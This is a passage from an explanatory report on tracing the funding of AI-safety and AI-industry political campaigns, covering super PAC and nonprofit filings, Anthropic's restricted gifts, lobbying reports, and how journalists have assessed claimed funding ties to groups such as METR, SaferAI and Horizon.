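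Grants that exceed spending are not good evidence of waste. A group that receives $1 million and spends $400,000 in a year may be hoarding money, but it may also have a three-year grant or be about to hire. The terms of the grant and the next year's accounts usually show which explanation is right.

### Budgets that grassroots groups report themselves

Much of the material for these comparisons comes from campaigns' own descriptions of themselves. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on 25 November 2026, is the broadest recent roundup of grassroots AI-safety groups. Vael Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, compiled it with an anonymous co-author. Gates warns that the groups wrote most of the entries themselves and that nobody has independently verified the claims. Budgets in these entries therefore count as "estimated" until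 a tax return or a set of accounts confirms them.

Grassroots groups publish figures fairly often, but rarely for money already spent. They publish most of these figures to raise money, and each one covers something different.

| Group | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | $440,000 for 2026 | A projected budget |
| PauseAI Global | Plans starting at €200,000 | What it would do at different levels of funding |
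| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | Its leader's estimate of its costs |
| ControlAI | $50 million a year | What it wants to spend |

None of these figures is an audited total, and they are not directly comparable, because an established budget is not equivalent to the lowest of several funding scenarios. PauseAI's published scenarios describe what it would do if it received a given sum, from running letter-writing workshops to giving small grants for volunteers' projects. Recording €200,000 as PauseAI Global's spending would therefore confuse a conditional plan with actual spending.

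Such figures can also go out of date in a few weeks. In a 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI Global warned that it would run out of money in October. On 30 September the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 round, which recommended $1,497,000 for the group. That is about €1.27 million at $1.18 to the euro, more than six times the €200,000 scenario. But a recommendation is not a payment, so PauseAI Global could have had little cash in October and still expected the largest income in its history.

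Gates argues that funders have badly neglected grassroots groups compared with the rest of AI safety, and that new money would help most if it arrived within weeks. Gates also argues that scarce funding makes groups timid, so they pass up ambitious work. If that is right, a small budget may reflect what a group thought it could raise more than what it could usefully spend. Accounts can help test part of this argument by showing how little money the groups have had. Whether they should have had more depends on how much their campaigns achieve, which accounts don't measure.

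## Tracing money in American elections

Some advocates try to elect or defeat members of Congress as well as persuade them. Federal law requires them to disclose this spending within days or weeks, while a tax return can take more than a year to appear. Their election reports also name donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4), which then gives the money to a super PAC. Two rival networks led AI election spending before the midterms of 3 November 2026. Public First wants stronger rules on AI, while Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state ones. Each has a 501(c)(4) as well as super PACs.

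### What a super PAC reports, and when

A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and trade unions, and spend them on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute. The super PAC files regular reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which puts them online. They list its payments and everyone who has given it more than $200 that year, with the donor's address, employer and occupation and the date and size of each gift.

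| Report | Period covered | Deadline in the 2026 cycle | Names donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | The three months just ended | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October | Yes |
| Pre-election | Up to 20 days before the vote | 12 days before the vote | Yes |
| Post-election | Up to 20 days after the general election | 3 December | Yes |
| Year-end | The rest of the year | 31 January 2027 | Yes |
| 24-hour and 48-hour | Large purchases of election advertising | One or two days after the ads appear | No |

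Readers can see a super PAC's spending long before they can see who paid for it. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026), the Public First network's super PAC for Democrats, reported on 24 April that it had spent $75,720 two days earlier on ads for Brian Poindexter, a congressional candidate in Ohio. In June, Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money, listed the committee as having raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million, probably because the site had combined recent spending notices with an older report of receipts. By 30 September the committee had reported raising $20.74 million and spending $20.07 million.

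Delays in disclosure can hide donors until after a vote. Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC, received $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June from five employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). On 12 June it passed $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). That committee was supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state law on AI safety, in a Democratic primary for Congress on 23 June. Public First filed the report naming the five donors on 15 July, more than three weeks after Bores lost.

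### Public First Action and Anthropic's restricted gift

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4). It gives money to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The super PACs' reports list Public First Action as the donor, but not the people who gave to it.

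The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* page shows no contributors to the nonprofit. It lists the group only as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate shortly before an election. Online ads do not count.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action to support public education and AI safeguards, without mentioning any restriction on election spending (Anthropic, 2026). Many journalists assumed the money would pay for campaigns, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

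In April Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic replied that it had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed this restriction, and acknowledges that Transformer had made the same assumption as other outlets.

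The restriction made it possible to work out something about the other donors. Quarterly reports filed that month showed that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because $5.5 million is less than $20 million, all of it could have been Anthropic's money if the gift had been unrestricted. With the restriction, the calculation is:

$5.5 million paid to super PACs − $0 from Anthropic = $5.5 million from other donors

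Other donors probably gave more than this, because they may also have paid for the nonprofit's work outside elections. The result depends on Public First Action keeping to Anthropic's terms, which outsiders cannot check because the gift agreement is not public.

The other donors to Public First Action are unnamed, but filings identify people who gave directly to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* counted six such individuals in the April filings. It named Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic; Peter Lofgren, a researcher there; and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave the most, $500,000. The article does not name the other three, but they were probably Girish Sastry, Todor Markov and Steven Adler, whose gifts to Jobs and Democracy PAC of $75,000, $50,000 and $10,000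 appear in Transformer's tracker. The $5.5 million does not include any of these six gifts, because it came through the nonprofit.

Public First Action had paid its super PACs more than four times as much by the October filings, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). The table combines her figures with those from Transformer's tracker.

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From Public First | From named individuals |
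|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $1.0m | None | $3.9m |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4m | $4.05m | $0.24m |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9m | $0.3m | Not established |
| Total | $24.3m | $4.35m | |

If Anthropic's account of its terms is accurate, at least $24.3 million of the election money came from other donors whom the public cannot identify. The $4.35 million from Public First was a transfer within the network, so adding up the three committees' receipts would count it twice.

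A search of the filings can miss part of the nonprofit's money. Jobs and Democracy PAC lists the nonprofit under two names, "Public First Action Inc" ($12.75 million) and "Public First Action" ($2.65 million), so a search for one exact name would find only part of the total. The committee also lists "Public First" as a donor, but that is the super PAC. Public First's own report has $1 million under "other federal receipts", a line meant for items such as dividends and interest. This is almost certainly the $1 million from Public First Action, and a reader who checked only the contributions line would miss it.

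In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and said publicly that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections. Its staff can still fund election spending with their own money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, which can spend it on campaigns. Employees can also each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that donates to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A report that "Anthropic" spent money on the midterms is unclear unless it specifies whether the money came from the company, its staff or their committee.

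Anthropic's restricted gifts may still have made more election spending possible. Election work cannot be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), which lawyers typically take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay below half. Without Anthropic, it would have to raise the education money elsewhere.

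The boundary between education and campaigning is also hard to draw. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad does not tell anyone how to vote, so the IRS does not necessarily treat it as election work.

Public First Action's total income is less certain than its payments to super PACs. On 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, so the traceable share was about a quarter, or up to 30 per cent if the total included gifts made directly to the super PACs. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return, which will give its total income, may not appear until November 2027.

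### The other side's money

Leading the Future is easier to trace because it is a super PAC and takes its large gifts directly. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October, so these donors supplied about 99 per cent of it. Named donors supplied roughly 15 per cent of the money received by Public First's super PACs, excluding any individual gifts to Defending Our Values PAC.

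Several totals are available for Leading the Future. The table's figures for its main committee come from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), which summarises FEC data. The advertising total comes from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which repeats a count by CNBC.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $125 million | What the group says it has raised |
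| $75.98 million | Receipts of the main committee to 14 October |
| $52.16 million | Payments by the main committee to 14 October |
| About $34 million | The network's spending for and against candidates to 20 October |
| $23.82 million | The main committee's balance on 14 October |

Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, but the filings support only a smaller sum. The group had already claimed the $125 million for the second half of 2025, when its main committee reported $50.3 million, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The claim may include gifts to affiliated groups as well as money that was only promised. The Brockmans later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and counting it as given would have doubled their apparent contribution.

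The main committee buys no election ads itself. It paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, including $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Adding the $52.16 million to the $34 million of advertising would count most of the advertising money twice.

Federal disclosure also leaves gaps. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, so the filings connect OpenAI's president, but not the company, to the campaign. Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Leading the Future has routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Disclosing payments to a new company does not identify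 who ultimately receives the money. A watchdog alleges that this routing breaks disclosure rules, though that is not an FEC finding.

The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that runs ads to persuade Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard. The super PAC, Leading the Future, helps fund the nonprofit, and because the money flows in that direction, the nonprofit does not hide the super PAC's donors. Transformer thinks the nonprofit almost certainly has other donors, but cites no document showing this.

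Innovation Council Action discloses even less. It is a 501(c)(4) led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Donald Trump, and it supports the Trump administration's approach to AI. The group said it planned to spend $100 million, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has raised that much. Its donors are unknown, so its traceable share is zero. In April Transformer expected it to create a super PAC. If it does, the FEC will publish the amounts it transfers to the super PAC, but not the names of the original donors.

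### Totals for the midterms

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on 14 October that AI-safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in the 2026 election cycle. Axios received the analysis as an exclusive and does not say who prepared it. The total includes donations by researchers at AI companies as well as spending by groups. CNBC counted $39 million in spending up to 20 October by groups that favour stronger safeguards. Direct gifts to candidates may explain most of the $9 million difference, though the two counts may also include different groups.

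Curi also reports that Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, raised $11.7 million. That total combines its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). It may overstate the group's election spending, since the nonprofit's money may have paid for other work.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, and describes the giving as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. It names Anthropic as a donor, so the total probably includes money that Anthropic gave on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

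The two networks claim more money than their filings show. A CNBC article that Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), reports that the two biggest AI groups had raised more than $200 million by July and spent at least $44 million on candidates. The $200 million figure appears to add Leading the Future's $125 million, which may include pledges, to Public First Action's $80 million, which includes restricted money.

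In its October filing, Leading the Future reported no donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. A related super PAC, Building the Future, also reported none, but then spent $400,000 on a Senate race in South Carolina. It must have raised that money after 30 September, so its donors would first appear in a later report.

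The post-election reports, due on 3 December, cover donations up to 23 November. On 2 December, Transformer's tracker still had the Public First committees' receipts only up to 30 September. In December, such a tracker's advertising figures may be two months newer than its donor figures, so the date beside each total matters. Jobs and Democracy PAC's advertising, for example, came to $18.49 million by 1 December, of which $15.03 million supported Bores.

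Election results are a poor guide to how much the money mattered. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* relays reports that most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future backed in November lost, but that the group had given most of its money to people likely to win anyway. A high success rate would therefore have shown little about its influence.

### Whether the nonprofit route is defensible

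Cohen told Transformer that Public First Action's use of a 501(c)(4) to hide some donors "seems pretty standard". Transformer also describes the practice as not uncommon in Washington. A 501(c)(4) can also do work that a super PAC is poorly suited to, such as polling, events and public education, and a donor may want to support all of it with one gift. Cohen himself gave to the super PAC, to counteract the AI industry's political spending, so his name is public.

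Transformer objects that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while concealing who pays for its election work. Transformer accepts that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, since rules for AI companies are meant to help the public judge dangerous systems and campaign-finance rules are meant to prevent corruption. But in both cases outsiders need disclosure to check what a powerful organisation is doing. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

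Calling the practice standard rebuts the charge of unusual secrecy but not the charge of inconsistency. The case for protecting donors from retaliation applies to some people at AI companies, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave to Public First under their own names, so fear of an employer cannot explain all of the $24.3 million. The group could at least name the donors who consent. Transformer's criticism also applies to Innovation Council Action and Build American AI, though in April neither was passing money to super PACs.

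### What lobbying reports add

Election filings do not cover lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, organisations and firms that lobby Congress or the executive branch above a low threshold must file a public report each quarter, due 20 days after the quarter ends. The report names the lobbyists, the issues and often the bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted, and gives an amount rounded to the nearest $10,000. For a 501(c)(4) whose tax return is a year away, that amount may be the only recent official figure. The report also shows what the group asked for, which an election ad may not mention.

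Lobbying reports do not generally list donors. A registration must name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively takes part in planning or supervising it. A foundation that gives only general support would not appear.

The word "income" in lobbying reports can mislead. An outside lobbying firm reports the income it received from a client, which is money the client spent. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, including payments to outside firms. If a campaign pays a firm $50,000 in a quarter and spends $70,000 on its own lobbying staff, the firm reports $50,000 of income and the campaign reports $120,000 of expenses. Adding the two figures would count the $50,000 twice. Neither report shows how much the campaign raised.

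A group's lobbying costs can be much lower than its income. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid outside lobbyists about a seventh of its revenue. A group can also raise money without spending it, or spend most of it on advertising.

Lobbying totals from different groups may not be comparable either, because some nonprofits may use the tax-law definition of lobbying in these reports instead of the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A group using the tax definition may include work in state legislatures or appeals to the public that a group using the other definition leaves out. A box on the form shows which definition the filer chose.

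Lobbying and election spending also need to be counted separately. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* reports that Coinbase and Ripple spent $18 million lobbying Congress from 2025 to August 2026, while the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $200 million on the midterm elections. Someone who read only the lobbying reports would have missed most of the industry's political spending. The proportions may be reversed for an AI campaign, because a group that briefs lawmakers full time may spend nothing on elections.

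## How journalists and researchers have reported who funds AI-risk campaigns

Most people learn who pays for a campaign from articles or social-media threads rather than from the filings. The writers use public grant lists, tax returns and registers, and some add interviews or leaked documents. Most of the payments they report are real, and their mistakes tend to come from inferring a motive from a payment without further evidence.

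### From receiving money to taking orders

Articles about campaign money make four different claims. They form a ladder, because each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The group received the donor's money | A grant list, a tax return or the group's own statement | Treating a recommendation or pledge as a payment |
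| The group depends on it | The donor's share of income over several years, and the chance of replacing it | Quoting a large sum without the group's total income |
| The group shares the donor's views | Public positions of both, preferably from before the grant | Assuming that all of a donor's grantees agree |
| The group acts on the donor's instructions | A contract, brief, email or witness showing that the donor asked and the group complied | Treating a friendship, a former job or a coincidence of dates as an instruction |

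Whether a group shares a donor's views doesn't show whether it depends on the donor's money. Foundations look for applicants who already agree with them, so agreement between a funder and a grantee is weak evidence of pressure. A change of position is better evidence. If a campaign had already spent two years calling for AI developers to be licensed when a foundation first supported it, the grant probably didn't create that view. If the campaign dropped the demand a month after a grant from an AI investor, a reader would have good reason to ask for the correspondence between them.

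### Politico on the Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is still one of the most detailed investigations of this kind. It examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had in effect created Horizon in 2022. Politico's larger claim was that this network pushed lawmakers to focus on the risk of human extinction rather than present harms such as bias, possibly to the benefit of AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

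The facts about money and placements came mostly from documents. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. It had also given the think tank RAND $15.5 million in two grants in the spring of 2023, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million in two grants since 2019. Open Philanthropy's public list of grants was the obvious place to check these sums. Horizon's website listed several placements and included the biography of a fellow who had gone straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two fellows in the room.

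The claim that the money distorted policy came from interviews. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in a licensing system that only the largest companies could handle. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask the source of the money. These are informed opinions about a conflict of interest, but none of them describes a fellow taking instructions from Open Philanthropy.

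Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than small ones. Both men pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

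Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, calling the number "in flux". The article shows that Horizon received the money and depended on it at the start, but not how much it still did in October 2023. Readers can now estimate that dependence by dividing the grants on Coefficient's list by the revenue on Horizon's tax returns for the same years.

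There is some evidence of shared views. In a planning document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The first statement is in some tension with the claim that nobody screened for beliefs, although being interested in a subject is different from holding a position on it.

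Politico came closest to showing coordinated lobbying with an email in which Jeff Alstott of RAND sent a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by a different billionaire. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He sent the email in the same month as one of RAND's Open Philanthropy grants. RAND confirmed the email, but said that Alstott wanted secrecy because the draft was not final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The email shows that Alstott was trying to persuade Congress, but not that a donor had asked him to.

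### Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving and the groups that evaluate Anthropic

In 2026 commentators turned their attention to the organisations that check AI companies' safety claims. Their main example of a personal tie was Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. These facts are public, and AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also reports the marriage and the job.

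*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the essay that misread Redwood Research's revenue, argues that these ties create a conflict of interest because Coefficient funds much of the research that could hold Anthropic to account. It reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but objects that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. The argument is therefore limited to the lack of a safeguard, and a published recusal policy covering Karnofsky's relatives and former colleagues would largely answer it.

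The essay's most useful example, which does not involve Coefficient, is SaferAI, an independent body that scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and, according to the essay, observes its board meetings. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method. However, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The essay counts three downgrades, but those scores show only two.

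The documented ties would justify a disclosure rule, as the essay argues, but they cannot show whether the scores are wrong. Anthropic's first place could reflect favouritism or better practices. To tell which, someone would have to compare SaferAI's ratings with ratings made on the same criteria by evaluators who receive no money from Anthropic's investors.

Errors in the totals also weaken the essay's claim about dependence. It gives $336 million as the total of Coefficient's AI-safety grants since 2017, and later as the total of Coefficient's grants to all causes since 2011. It also describes the Anthropic founders' pledge, which it estimates at $37.8 billion, as roughly seven times that figure, when the pledge is more than 110 times as large.

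### Kevin Bass and the $7.7 billion stake

The most widely read version of the argument was a post on X by the Substack writer Kevin Bass on 14 September 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and that Amodei had suggested for the role. He claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because the foundation behind much AI-safety work holds billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. He also claimed that the same money pays for journalism that spreads alarm about AI.

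Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* compared Bass's claims with some of the records, but warned that it had not checked whether the claims were true. Forbes estimated that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a stake of no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent is $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is an upper limit. In Taiwan, udn's *稱找第三方評鑑機構衡量模型風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論* gave the figure as $770 million, presumably by misplacing a decimal point.

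Bass also claimed that this stock makes up most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation". The foundation's latest available tax return shows $10.1 billion of assets and does not name Anthropic, but it groups private investments under general headings and probably covers 2024, before the stake moved. If the foundation now holds the shares, and its other assets are still worth about $10 billion, the stake would be around 43 per cent of the total, which is a very large share but less than a majority.

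The evidence is weakest for the link between the foundation and METR. In August 2026 METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months, without saying who had promised how much. Malone and Malone, commentators who oppose AI regulation, report that Bass could match only one public grant to that period, $350,000 from the Packard Foundation, or about half of one per cent of the total. Most or none of the other $70.65 million might come from Moskovitz, so the public record supports neither Bass's claim of dependence nor a confident denial of it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is not sympathetic to the funders, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bass, describing METR as having deliberately spread its funding across foundations outside the usual network.

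Protos also wrongly describes the $71 million as "annualized" commitments of $142 million. If the commitments cover several years, METR's yearly income could be well below $71 million.

METR says it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company and that it refuses money from AI developers. It does accept free use of their models. If METR's account is accurate, no one there is on Anthropic's payroll in the ordinary sense. The first two steps of Bass's case against journalists have better support. Coefficient lists two awards totalling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting, and Bass offers no document showing otherwise.

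| Link | What records or the parties confirm | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Coefficient | He co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president and works at Anthropic | His ties affect its grants |
| Tallinn and SaferAI | He is its main funder and invested in Anthropic | Its ratings favour Anthropic |
| Moskovitz and METR | A nonprofit holds his former Anthropic stake | METR depends on that stake and protects its value |
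| Coefficient and Tarbell | Coefficient supplied most of Tarbell's money as of 2025 | Tarbell's journalists write what Coefficient wants |

The theory is also hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it. A favourable review of Anthropic would be taken as evidence that the evaluator is protecting its donors' shares, and an alarming one as feeding the publicity that supposedly makes the company more valuable. Critics who want to test for bias need to say in advance which findings would count against the theory.

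METR's dependence on access is easier to establish than its dependence on money. In a letter of 4 December 2026 to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, wrote that METR had studied Anthropic's internal data on how far AI speeds up the company's research. The published report had redactions, and Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing parts. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A developer that controls the evidence can limit what the public learns from an evaluator, however the evaluator is funded.

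### Humans First and arguments from personal ties

Critics on the right have made a stronger case against Humans First, a group that organises protests against data centres and describes itself as a conservative movement. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites incorporation records, reviewed by Fox News, that list Center for AI Safety staff as the group's initial employees, and an NBC News report that the center lent the group start-up money. Tax returns confirming the loan should list it among the center's assets and Humans First's debts.

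These findings are evidence about who built the group, which its public description leaves out, but they do not show who runs it now. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* claims that the founders, whom it calls left-wing effective altruists, still have operational control. According to The Dossier, the columnist Virginia Heffernan replied that the founders had fostered the group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them. Minutes showing who appoints the board would help decide between these accounts, as would the terms of the loan. Townhall's other evidence, that a Green Party chapter helped organise one protest, is barely relevant to either.

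It also matters who promotes such a finding. Townhall illustrated its article with posts from the Innovation Council, which backs the Trump administration's AI policy. A related nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, does not disclose its donors. This doesn't affect whether the incorporation records are authentic.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* relies much more on indirect links. It ties Guidelight AI Standards, which helped to organise a July 2026 open letter by AI company employees, to effective altruism through its leaders' former jobs, an old forum account and a political donation. Guidelight's co-leader Steven Adler made the donation to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First Action. The article says Anthropic is the main funder of Public First Action, but Anthropic supplied only about a quarter of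 what the group said it had raised by the end of June. Under the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of its money could have reached Jobs and Democracy PAC.

The same article says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is its president and Tallinn is one of five directors. Both chains contain real links, but each extra step adds a chance of error. No step in either chain is a payment from a donor to Guidelight with instructions attached.

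David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has gone furthest, calling the whole field a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) traced the funding he criticised largely to effective altruists and noted that they disagree about how heavily to regulate AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. That is a fair reply to the claim that the movement is centrally directed, but a few donors can shape a movement without leading it by choosing which groups get the money to grow.

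### Subpoenas and letters from Congress

Journalists have to rely on what groups publish or sources give them, while courts and congressional committees can compel disclosure. This power could reveal donors whose names tax law keeps private, but it has so far produced little public information in cases involving AI groups.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. Elon Musk was suing the company at the time over its move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the TechCrunch report *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had raised objections after Musk sued. One of them, Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. In effect, OpenAI suspected that Musk might be behind the opposition.

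A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to *The Influence Machine*, an essay from the same newsletter as *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the subpoena demanded all documents about his communications with Musk, including on AI bills that Encode supported. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation.

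The essay mentions no document from the subpoenas that shows Musk paying Encode. Public sources show a distant link, since the Stanford Review lists the Future of Life Institute among Encode's disclosed supporters and Musk paid for the institute's first research grants about a decade ago. But since 2021 the institute has been funded mainly by Vitalik Buterin's gift, so its support for Encode is very weak evidence that Musk funded Encode. Encode's brief shows that it agreed with Musk about one lawsuit, and neither the subpoena nor the grant records establish more than that.

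The essay also places a fake interview request to Calvin, from a website with links to the industry's political consultants, months before the subpoena. The request almost certainly came after it, because the website began publishing in late December 2025, when Kwon had already defended the subpoenas in public. The two events are therefore poor evidence of a planned sequence.

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about foreign organisations that influence American AI policy. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain and raised the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and report their payments. The letter asked the Justice Department for information and was not a finding that GovAI had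 broken the law. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is more informative about foreign money, showing that in 2025 Tallinn, an Estonian, pledged GovAI up to $696,000 in matching funds.

The congressional inquiry of 2026 closest to this subject concerns opponents of data centres. On 22 September two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authority to investigate whether nonprofits with links to China had helped fund that opposition, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). In their letter, the chairmen claim that a network around Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, moved $278 million to American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous donor-advised fund. None of the organisations the committee subpoenaed in July is an AI-safety group.

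The committee's more specific figures came from earlier reporting rather than its subpoenas. According to that reporting, Singham's donor-advised fund gave The People's Forum over $22 million between 2017 and 2022, and Tricontinental, another nonprofit, over $16 million. Zhang (2026), in *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas*, reports that the three subpoenaed groups had not supplied the documents by mid-October and that the chairman threatened to question 21 of their officials and staff under oath. BreakThrough News, the third group, responded that the committee was targeting its journalists for their political views and that the group takes no outside editorial direction.

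If the reported transfers are accurate, the sums are large enough to raise the question of whether the recipients depend on them. Whether anyone in China directed campaigns against data centres is a separate matter. OpenAI found covert accounts, probably from China, that attacked data centres online. It said the accounts exploited existing local disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed.

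### Model Republic turns the method round

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning about AI, and critics of AI safety responded with many posts about who funds such warnings. In an investigation that month, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that people and groups with ties to the AI industry were driving much of this response.

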